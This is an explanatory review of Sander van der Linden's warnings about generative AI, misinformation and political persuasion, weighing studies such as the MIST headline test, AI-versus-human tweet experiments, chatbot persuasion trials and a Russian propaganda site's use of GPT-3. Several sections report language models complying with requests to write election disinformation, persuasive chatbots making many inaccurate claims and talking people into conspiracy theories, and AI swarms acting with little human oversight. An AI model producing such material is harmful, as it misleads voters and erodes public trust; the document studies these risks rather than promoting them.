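# Sander van der Linden on generative AI, misinformation and persuasion

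## The warnings, and the experiment with AI-written headlines behind them

Sander van der Linden is a professor of social psychology at the University of Cambridge and head of its Social Decision-Making Laboratory, which studies why people believe false claims and how they can learn to resist them. He described this research for general readers in *Foolproof: Why We Fall for Misinformation and How to Build Immunity* (2023), which compares misinformation to a virus. He also helped create *Bad News*, an online game whose players gather followers by posting fake news. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he has warned repeatedly about generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or sound on request.

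Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive or harm. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and can write and converse, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 or the models behind ChatGPT. Microtargeting means sending different messages to different people based on data about them, such as their traits or online behaviour. Debunking corrects a false claim after people have seen it. Prebunking, or psychological inoculation, warns people about a false claim or manipulation technique and refutes a weakened example before they see the real one.

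### The public statements

In a June 2023 Q&A with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, van der Linden said that AI was "part of the problem" because some people would use it to deceive, but that ChatGPT was also good at writing prebunks and could help produce accurate content in bulk. Van der Linden expected a race between the two uses and saw this as a reason to put prevention first.

Two weeks later the university announced a new quiz from the same laboratory, the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST), which scores how well people tell real news headlines from false ones written by an AI model. In the University of Cambridge's release, *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*, van der Linden called misinformation one of the biggest challenges facing democracies. Rakoen Maertens, the psychologist who led the work, recalled that the model had produced thousands of fake headlines in seconds,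 and described this as "eye-opening and alarming".

In a more pessimistic essay for WIRED in January 2024, van der Linden cited the headline experiment as evidence that Americans fall for AI-written falsehoods. He predicted that such material would reach voters in that year's elections, often without their noticing, and argued for limits on the use of AI in political campaigns. In 2026 he and his co-authors wrote about AI swarms, in which many AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities coordinate and adapt toward a shared goal with little human oversight.

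These statements combine four claims: that false content has become cheap to make, that people believe it, that campaigns can tailor it to individuals, and that it will damage elections. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest. The headline experiment involved no tailoring and no election, so it can provide evidence only about the first two.

### How the group made the headlines

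Van der Linden's accounts differ on which model wrote the headlines. In the CJR interview he said it was ChatGPT, which the group had used "before it was cool"; in the WIRED essay he said it was GPT-2. The university's release names "ChatGPT version 2", which never existed. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023), with van der Linden as senior author, confirm in their research paper, *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, that they used GPT-2. OpenAI released that model in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards.

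Van der Linden told CJR that the group used an AI model to produce fake headlines participants had never seen, so that memory could not distort the results. The group did not design the exercise to measure how persuasive AI is. Researchers who test belief in misinformation can use falsehoods already in circulation, but some participants will remember them or know which political side they belong to. Researchers can also invent falsehoods, but the set may be narrow or slanted. Generated headlines seemed to avoid both problems.

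The team gave GPT-2 a small set of example statements from five existing research scales. Some measure belief in conspiracy theories, one measures receptivity to profound-sounding nonsense, and one consists of deceptive headlines. GPT-2 then produced thousands of similar new headlines, and the researchers removed duplicates and clearly irrelevant ones. They took headlines for the true half of the test from outlets that a media-rating site scored as highly factual and least biased, including the Pew Research Center, Gallup, Reuters and the Associated Press.

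This gave 413 candidates, true and false together. Four misinformation experts sorted each one as real or fake without seeing the others' answers, and the team kept the 289 that at least three of them had sorted correctly. A further review cut these to 100, of which 44 were false. Next, 409 Americans from the online research platform Prolific sorted all 100. The team dropped headlines whose answers hung together poorly with the rest, and picked the final ten true and ten false ones with item response theory, a standard method for building tests. In the version that Maertens and colleagues used, the chance that a person sorts a headline correctly is

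P = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the headline, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates able from less able people. The 0.5 at the front is there because a guesser is right half the time. The team wanted headlines with high discrimination and a spread of difficulties. The hardest false headline in the final set was "Government Officials Have Manipulated Stock Prices to Hide Scandals", with a = 3.50 and b = 0.53. Put these values into the formula, with θ = 0 for a person of average ability, and P comes to about 0.57, hardly better than a coin toss.

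Each correct answer earns a point, for a total out of 20, with separate scores out of ten for spotting real news and for spotting fake news. A person who calls everything fake gets ten on the fake headlines and zero on the real ones, so Maertens and colleagues added two measures of bias, one for excessive distrust and one for gullibility. They then validated the test in larger American and British samples, and the paper's three studies had 8,504 participants in total. Individual scores are fairly noisy. When people took the test again after eight or nine months, their new scores correlated at only 0.58 with their first ones (1 would be perfect agreement), though they had sorted 100 headlines the first time instead of 20.

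### What Americans made of them

The percentages in the WIRED essay come from a survey that the polling company YouGov ran from 3 to 9 April 2023. YouGov showed the 20 headlines, three of them slightly reworded, to 1,516 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel and weighted the sample to match the population. On average, respondents sorted 13 of the 20 correctly.

Van der Linden wrote that 41% of Americans believed the headline "Certain Vaccines Are Loaded with Dangerous Chemicals and Toxins" and that 46% believed the one about stock prices. YouGov's published results, *Misinformation Susceptibility* (2023), list 42% for vaccines and the same 46% for stock prices. The one-point difference is well within the survey's margin of error of about three points. The choice of examples matters more, because both headlines were among the four that fooled the most people. Only 19% believed that American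 nuclear tests had caused Ebola, and 20% believed that officials had manipulated the weather to cause storms. Across all ten false headlines, an average of 34% answered "real".

The same table shows that respondents misjudged true headlines nearly as often as fake ones, which the essay left out. On average, 31% of them called a true headline fake. For a Pew headline reporting largely positive attitudes toward the European Union, the share was 39%, close to the share who believed the vaccine headline. People who reject almost a third of accurate news and accept a third of invented news seem unsure rather than especially gullible.

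According to the University of Cambridge, only 11% of respondents under 30 got more than 16 headlines right, compared with 36% of those aged 65 or over, contrary to the common stereotype that older people are easier to fool. But YouGov found that adults under 45 also did worse on the true headlines, getting about six out of ten right while older adults got eight, so some of what looks like susceptibility among the young is a general distrust of news.

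### What the experiment can show

The experiment supports van der Linden on cost, since even a weak model from 2019 could produce false headlines faster than any person and at almost no expense per headline. But people still had to narrow thousands of outputs down to ten, through several rounds of expert review and a trial on 409 people. The 46% figure therefore describes one of the most successful headlines left after that selection, not what GPT-2 typically wrote.

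The evidence on belief is thinner. The MIST contains no false headlines written by people, so it cannot show whether GPT-2's were more or less convincing than human ones. Participants in the first study also judged human-written falsehoods in two other tests, one on COVID-19 claims and one on misleading social media posts, and those who did well on the MIST tended to do well on these too (correlations of 0.58 and 0.50). These correlations are good evidence that the MIST measures a general skill, but they don't allow a comparison of AI with human writing, because the tests differed in topic and answer scale.

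It is also unclear how much of the headlines' appeal came from the model. Maertens and colleagues acknowledge that themes such as vaccines, government and manipulation were already present in the examples they gave to GPT-2. The vaccine headline repeated an old accusation, though its wording may have been new in 2023. A respondent who already thought that vaccines contain toxins would have marked it as real whoever had written it. YouGov's breakdown by party also suggests that existing beliefs influenced the answers. In that breakdown, 60% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats believed a false headline about the government manipulating public opinion on genetic engineering, and respondents on both sides tended to accept headlines that suited their party, true or false.

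It is also unclear what people meant when they answered "real". Magda Osman, a Cambridge researcher who had no part in the study, worried in *Scientific American*'s *How Susceptible Are You to Misinformation?* that some headlines were too ambiguous for a plain real-or-fake label. She gave the example of a true headline about Democrats supporting science spending more than Republicans, which could refer to voters or to members of Congress, and the answer depends on which. The stock-price headline has a similar weakness, as it names no officials, country or date. Some people may also have answered "real" because they could imagine a newspaper printing the headline, even if they didn't believe it themselves. Researchers also use other questions to test how people judge headlines, and nobody knew whether results from differently worded studies could be compared. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues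 (2022), a group that included van der Linden, therefore compared five questions on 2,622 Americans, using the MIST headlines. The questions asked whether a headline was real or fake, or how accurate, manipulative, reliable or trustworthy it was.

A forced choice also hides doubt. In a 2026 poll, the health research organisation KFF asked Americans to rate four false claims about vaccines on a scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". Far more people chose "definitely false" than "definitely true", but at least half gave a less certain answer. In a test with only two options, people who are unsure still have to pick one, so some of the 42% who picked "real" for the vaccine headline were presumably guessing.

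The largest gap is that the survey measured how people judged headlines, not whether the headlines changed their minds. YouGov asked each person once. It did not measure attitudes before and after, and it had no control group that saw other headlines. The survey therefore cannot show whether the vaccine headline made anyone warier of vaccines, let alone whether a political one would have changed anyone's vote.

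The result is also limited because the MIST headlines are fabricated. In the CJR interview, van der Linden argued that wholly fabricated stories are a small part of the problem, and that misleading news with a grain of truth in it does more harm. Van der Linden's example was a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, which was accurate but suggested a link that nobody had established. If van der Linden is right, a test of fabricated headlines leaves out the more harmful kind of misinformation.

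### AI-written falsehoods against human-written ones

The WIRED essay relied on another study for the comparison that the MIST lacks. Van der Linden said the study was published in *Science*, but it appears to be *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023), which was published in a sister journal, *Science Advances*. The researchers showed 697 people tweets on subjects such as climate change and vaccine safety. Some tweets were accurate and some false, and both kinds included tweets by Twitter users and tweets by GPT-3. Participants had to decide whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it.

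Participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones, as van der Linden reported. GPT-3's false tweets were also slightly harder to recognise as false. The average score for recognising disinformation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 for human tweets and 0.89 for GPT-3's. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.0032), but participants caught the great majority of falsehoods from either source. The paper's title describes the direction of the result fairly but is a poor guide to its size. GPT-3 fulfilled 80 of 102 requests for disinformation, compared with 99 of 101 for accurate information.

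Other experiments from the same period had conflicting results. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) review several of them in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Kreps and colleagues had GPT-2 write news articles from a single sentence of a *New York Times* story, and readers found the AI-written articles at least as credible as human ones. Bashardoust and colleagues, however, found that readers rated fake news as less accurate when an AI had written it.

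Williams and colleagues then ran a much larger test of their own. They asked 13 models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 3 of April 2024, for everything a disinformation campaign in Britain might need: news articles, social media profiles, posts, and replies. The invented stories concerned changes to local voting arrangements and misconduct by members of Parliament. Most of the models broadly complied. In experiments with 2,340 participants, text from almost every model released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time, and text from two models scored higher than text by human writers. The researchers add that such content costs far less than a traditional operation, which had to pay teams of writers. Models have improved much since Llama 3, so these results are more likely to understate than overstate what a campaign could do now.

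This supports van der Linden's claim about cost much better than the GPT-2 headlines did, and it bears out the prediction that voters would often not notice AI authorship. But Williams and colleagues measured whether text seems human, not whether readers believe it. Readers could think a real neighbour wrote a post and still reject what it says.

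## Does AI make tailored political messages more persuasive?

Van der Linden also claims that AI lets campaigns tailor messages to individuals. In the WIRED essay, he says that to microtarget well, a campaign needs hundreds of variants of a message to find out which wording works on which group. Writing them was slow and expensive when people had to do it. A chatbot can produce them almost instantly and almost for free, so he concludes that the main obstacle to microtargeting disappears.

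A group at the University of Bristol made much the same argument in a Scientific American opinion article, *Political Ads Tailored to Voters' Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*. The group had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a Facebook ad calling for vaccines to be available to everyone. The version for people high in openness to experience, a personality trait that includes willingness to consider new ideas, began "Experience the extraordinary", while the version for people low in openness recommended "the traditional approach".

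Examples like this leave little doubt that tailoring has become cheap. But it makes messages more persuasive only if different people respond differently to the same message. If one version works best on everybody, sending some voters another version will persuade them less. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite a body of research in which such differences were rare and political messages moved most groups by similar amounts. They also cite newer studies that found gains from tailoring, though only on some issues.

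### The Amsterdam deepfake

The essay cites an experiment from Amsterdam with a deepfake, a video that AI has altered to show someone saying or doing something they never did. This appears to be Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*. They recruited 278 people in the Netherlands, about half of them Christians. One group saw a five-second clip in which a leading politician from the Christian Democratic party (CDA) seemed to joke, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." The other saw the original footage.

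The deepfake somewhat lowered viewers' ratings of the politician, to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.62 in the control group. Viewers rated the party 4.46 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the control group rated it 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on targeting is much weaker. Everyone in the deepfake group saw the same video, and the researchers treated the Christians as the targeted audience because the joke should have offended them most. But Christians showed no significant drop in their opinion of the politician, while nonreligious viewers did. A larger effect appeared only among Christians who prayed at least weekly and had voted for the CDA. In this subgroup, the politician's average score was 4.72 after the deepfake and 5.43 after the original, and the party's was 6.07 after the deepfake and 7.30 after the original. These averages come from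 14 people who saw the deepfake and 10 who saw the original. The reported p-value for the politician, 0.04, matches a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. Dobber and colleagues concluded that deepfakes in general are a greater worry than microtargeted ones.

### Tailored text against generic text

Two papers from 2024 tested the kind of AI-written text that the essay's argument is about. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), of the Bristol group, had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite political ads for people high or low in openness. About 800 British participants per model each rated ten ads for persuasiveness. The researchers used a personality questionnaire to measure how well each ad matched each reader.

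Ratings of ChatGPT's ads fell slightly as the mismatch between the reader's openness and the ad's grew. The coefficient was −0.03 per standard deviation of mismatch, on a 1-to-5 rating scale. For GPT-3's ads it was −0.01, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect was stronger for existing Facebook ads that no AI had rewritten, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.08 in two samples.

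Simchon and colleagues calculated that a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch. Their simulation counts people as persuaded when they rate an ad above the midpoint of the scale, but a reader can call an ad persuasive without changing their mind. The researchers defend the measure with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated moderately (0.41) with attitudes or intentions. The small advantage seems hard to remove, since it persisted despite pop-up warnings in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025).

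Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions directly. Each of their 8,587 American participants answered questions about ten characteristics, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words supporting one of four political positions. Some participants received a message based on their own characteristics, some received one based on false characteristics, and some received a generic message. A control group received no message.

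Averaged over the four issues, correctly tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and generic ones by 6.20. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226), but it was in the opposite direction from what proponents of microtargeting would expect. On sanctions against China, the generic message was clearly better, raising support by 11.94 points compared with 7.29 for tailored messages. Messages based on nine of the reader's characteristics did no better than those based on one. Messages based on false characteristics raised support by only 3.12 points, significantly less than generic ones. A campaign with bad data might therefore do worse by tailoring than by sending everyone its best message.

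GPT-4 may have relied on crude stereotypes of each group, which a better model could avoid. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with two critics that their own result does not prove AI tailoring ineffective. But a separate experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for microtargeted messages over a single generic one, although most of its AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. Generic text is persuasive enough to matter without tailoring. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that it changed attitudes on several policies, including polarised ones such as an assault weapons ban, in experiments with 4,829 people.

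### When the message can answer back

The models in the 2024 papers are more than three years old, and they wrote single messages. Later experiments let people converse with the AI, and one of them provides the best evidence for van der Linden's claim. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assigned 900 people a side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and had them debate it with another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

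GPT-4 with those facts had 81.2% higher odds of moving participants toward its side than a human opponent without them. An odds ratio of 1.812 means that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4% of comparisons, excluding ties. Without the facts, its advantage fell to 21.9%, which could be due to chance. Having the facts did not measurably help human opponents. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), and each of the four combinations of opponent and data had only 150 debates. The advantage of tailored GPT-4 over humans was not significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

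A far larger set of experiments found a much smaller effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included demographics and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. Other changes did much more:

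| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
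| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

One possible reason for the disagreement is that Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. With so little space, choosing the right argument for the person may matter more than in a long exchange. The small sample could also have exaggerated the effect.

The 0.43-point figure does not cover every kind of tailoring. A chatbot with no personal data on its user still responds to what the person types, so part of the gain from conversation may come from adapting to the individual. If so, AI does tailor messages effectively, but in a different way from the one the WIRED essay describes. Tailoring through conversation needs neither personal data nor hundreds of variants written in advance, but it does require the voter to talk to the chatbot.

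Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue by giving information, the share was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors were probably a by-product of the persuasion rather than a cause of it, since telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

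In December 2025, *Nature* published experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues on choices between real candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political ads. David Rand, a co-author of the *Nature* study and of the 2025 Hackenburg experiments, called the general shift "not a huge effect" in Scientific American. These figures describe whole conversations and don't isolate the effect of tailoring. According to Nature Asia (2025), a commentary published with the paper warned that such chatbots can spread inaccuracies unevenly between political sides even when instructed to stay truthful.

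*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people ranging from ordinary volunteers to world-champion debaters. When instructed to provide information, the AI out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

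Chatbots can also use persuasion to correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that these conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. In 2026, Costello and another group of co-authors reported that models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. A chatbot's effect on public opinion therefore depends heavily on who gives it instructions.

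### What a small advantage is worth

Suppose a campaign wants to persuade a million voters by chatbot and is deciding whether to add personal data. The expected gain in people persuaded is

extra people = N × r × c × g × d

where N is the number of voters, r is the share the campaign reaches, c is the share of those who complete the conversation, g is the gain from tailoring, and d is the fraction of the effect left on election day.

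This estimate uses the 0.43 points from the 2025 Hackenburg experiments for g and generously assumes that one point of average opinion equals one person in a hundred changing sides. It also assumes, as guesses for illustration, that the campaign reaches half the voters and that one in ten of those completes the conversation. The decay rates come from measurements of whole conversations, so applying them to the gain from tailoring is a further assumption. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, after five to ten months.

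| Assumptions | Completed conversations | Extra people persuaded by tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes part and votes at once | 1,000,000 | 4,300 |
| Half reached, one in ten completes, no decay | 50,000 | 215 |
| The same, with the vote a month later (40% left) | 50,000 | 86 |
| The same, with the vote five to ten months later (15% left) | 50,000 | 32 |

Given the confidence interval for g, the 86 could be anywhere from 44 to 128. The conversations themselves have a much larger effect. At the 9.4-point average across conditions in the 2025 experiments, the same 50,000 conversations would change about 1,880 minds a month later. Doubling the reach would add another 1,880, so a campaign would gain far more by looking for more people willing to talk than for more data about them. It might still add the data, since doing so costs little and a few dozen votes can decide a very close local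 race.

An ordinary ad requires less of voters than a conversation does, so c would be higher. But for single messages, Hackenburg and Margetts found no reliable advantage from tailoring to use as the value of g.

### From paid participants to voters

The participants in these experiments had signed up for paid studies. In the 2025 Hackenburg experiments they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. But a voter with other things to do might never start one. People may also be warier of a campaign's chatbot than of a researcher's. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 study of conversations about economic misconceptions, found that the models were less persuasive when people thought they were politically biased.

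Participants also typically heard only one persuader on each issue, whereas in an election the other side replies. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect would probably cancel out, and a lasting advantage would go to whichever side had better models or reached more people. Voters also argue about politics with friends and relatives, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI, though more persuasive than strangers, may not be more persuasive than people the voter knows and trusts.

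The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* lists the difficulty of reaching voters and the limited effect of AI microtargeting among the reasons to doubt that AI swings elections. Platforms can block automated accounts, and messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. But the 2026 Hackenburg paper cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, without any campaign having to find them.

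## The 2024 election forecast and the 2026 warning about AI swarms

In a January 2024 WIRED essay, van der Linden predicted that AI-made falsehoods would appear in that year's elections, that voters would often fail to notice them, and that AI would "undermine democratic elections" unless governments limited its use in campaigns. The third prediction is the hardest to check because he did not say whether undermining an election meant changing the result, misleading some voters or weakening trust in the vote. It also depended on what governments did, so a defender could credit new rules for any election that AI did not appear to undermine.

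### What happened in 2024

The first prediction was right. That same month, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire's Democratic primary received automated phone calls in an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, according to the Munich Security Conference. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) report in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that deepfakes also appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India and Indonesia. But this was a safe prediction, because a fake audio clip had already gone viral two days before Slovakia's 2023 election. In the clip, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost, though it is unclear whether the clip contributed to the loss.

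How common such material was is a separate question. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay collected counts from several countries in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute:

| Place | Material examined | Amount involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than 24, about 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral disinformation in the general election | 16 confirmed cases |
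| EU and France | Viral disinformation in both elections combined | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers had identified | Under 1% |

Older methods were far more common, such as real pictures with false captions, invented quotations and false statements. In India, campaigns also used AI to translate speeches and imitate dead politicians, and some observers thought this did more to help the campaigns communicate with voters than to deceive anyone.

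These counts include only material that someone recognised as AI-made. A cloned voice or an odd-looking video is easier to recognise than a paragraph of text. If van der Linden was right that people often fail to notice AI-made material, fact-checkers will have missed some too, and the true figures are higher by an unknown amount.

Experiments support his second prediction, since readers could rarely tell AI text from human text. The evidence from real campaigns is more mixed. In Argentina's 2023 election, the candidates labelled their AI images or made them too absurd to fool anybody, and the few AI videos in South Africa's election were mostly crude. Half of the uses in WIRED's own worldwide collection of cases were not deceptive. Campaigns often made no attempt to hide AI content, though some voters surely missed some of it.

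On the third prediction, reviewers mostly agree that the damage fell short of the warnings. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* reached that conclusion, as did Simon and Altay. None of the counts above covers later elections, such as the US midterms of November 2026, when campaigns had much better models.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

The most detailed field evidence concerns DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories almost word for word, mainly from an American partisan site and Russian state media. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories with a chosen slant. They carelessly published some of the model's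 notes, including an explanation that an article favoured Republicans and Trump as instructed.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had slumped in the two months before, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slump as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the gain. They also report that the articles became more varied, as measured by entropy:

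H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that a statistical model assigns to topic i, out of 28 topics. H is zero if an article has a single topic and grows as its content spreads over more of them. The average H per article rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles mixed more topics, but this does not necessarily mean that the site covered more subjects. The operators could now take stories from mainstream outlets, and from Russian ones in translation, and add the slant afterwards, which is better evidence of wider coverage.

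To find out whether quality suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Readers found the site about equally credible in both cases, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513). Both sets of articles moved readers toward the writer's main point, the older ones slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance.

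This is good support for van der Linden's claim about cost, from a real operation that used a model far weaker than today's. It is not evidence that AI made the propaganda more convincing. Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read the site, and they acknowledge that its operators may have made other changes at the same time. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one of the site's false stories, about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. But the AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

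### The case that the fears are overblown

Before the WIRED essay appeared, *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) disputed the common fears that generative AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it more closely to individual readers.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already holds far more of it than anyone reads, and a small, very active minority accounts for most of the consumption. These people tend to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, and they seek out such material. Adding more changes little if most people don't want it and have no attention to spare.

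On quality, the critics point out that Photoshop has long allowed convincing fakes, yet propagandists often settle for cruder ones because those work. Most people also get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved falsehoods. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that, because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable news before misinformation had the advantage.

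They note that AI lowers the cost of writing personalised messages but not of delivering them. Experiments on personalisation have mostly supported their doubts.

Their evidence came mainly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they acknowledge that the effects could be worse elsewhere. They also set aside, as entirely speculative, the possibility that chatbots posing as people might befriend large numbers of social media users and then feed them falsehoods. The 2026 warning about swarms is largely about this possibility.

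By 2025, Simon and Altay had evidence from actual elections and a longer argument about persuasion. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. American campaigns in 2024 mostly used AI for routine tasks such as drafting emails. Simon and Altay consider lying politicians, the intimidation of election officials and obstacles to voting greater threats to democracy. These comparisons apply better to AI-written ads than to AI conversations, which have changed opinions more than ads in experiments but which campaigns had hardly used by then.

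### Van der Linden's replies

In the CJR interview, Van der Linden argues that partly true but misleading news does more harm than fabricated stories. This is one answer to the claim that fake news is rare, since people may often be misled even where fabrications are uncommon. But it also weakens the case against AI in particular, because an editor can put a misleading headline on an accurate story without a language model. Simon and Altay make a similar point about politicians who use true reports of crimes by individual immigrants to support false claims about immigrants in general.

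In *Disinformation threatens global elections* (2024), van der Linden, McIntyre and Lewandowsky answer those who doubt that disinformation can sway elections. They note that the winning margin is under 3% in nearly a quarter of elections, so a small effect could be enough. They also cite a finding that, among previous Barack Obama voters who believed at least two fake headlines about Hillary Clinton, only 17% voted for her. This does not prove that the headlines lost her votes, because people who had already turned against Clinton would have been more willing to believe bad stories about her.

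In June 2024, van der Linden and six other researchers published a comment in *Nature*, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2024). They argue that people believe false claims more when they hear them repeatedly, and that corrections only partly undo the damage. Their main political example is the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. In a July 2023 survey, almost 40% of Americans and almost 70% of Republicans denied that the result was legitimate. People who believe the claim have also mounted hate campaigns against poll workers.

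This is a strong example of a falsehood harming democracy, but it spread without generative AI, and its most prominent source was the sitting president, so it fits the critics' view that politicians matter more than technology. The comment also compares calls to wait for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. That is unfair to critics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier, who offer their own evidence and explicitly say they do not oppose regulating AI.

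Researchers remain divided over how much misinformation matters. Scientific American's *Combating misinformation runs deeper than swatting away fake news* reports that the same issue of *Nature* carried a review that found exposure to misinformation low and concentrated. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2025), van der Linden and several of the same co-authors dispute the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence. Critics replied in *Misinformation is a symptom*. They agree that misinformation should not be ignored and that it shapes the particular false beliefs people hold, such as that vaccines cause autism, but they doubt that it causes behaviour such as refusing a vaccine. In their view, polarisation and mistrust make people want misinformation.

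Much of the argument about AI depends on this disagreement. If misinformation is mostly a symptom, making it easier to produce will do little harm. But if it changes what people do, a larger supply could be dangerous, provided it reaches people who would not have looked for it.

### Why the lack of a visible swing settles little

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces, such as results far from the polls. That is a good argument against large effects. Small ones would be invisible. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and even a dedicated experiment needs a huge sample to find a small change. In a close two-way race, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

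n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the change in vote share. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. For a change of five percentage points (d = 0.05), each group needs about 1,570 people. For half a point, each needs about 157,000. An actual election is harder still, because there is no second group that voted without AI.

A half-point effect could decide a very close race, but the difficulty of detecting such a small effect is no reason to believe it exists. Falsehoods from opposing sides may cancel out, and the people who see the most propaganda often already support the candidate it promotes. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

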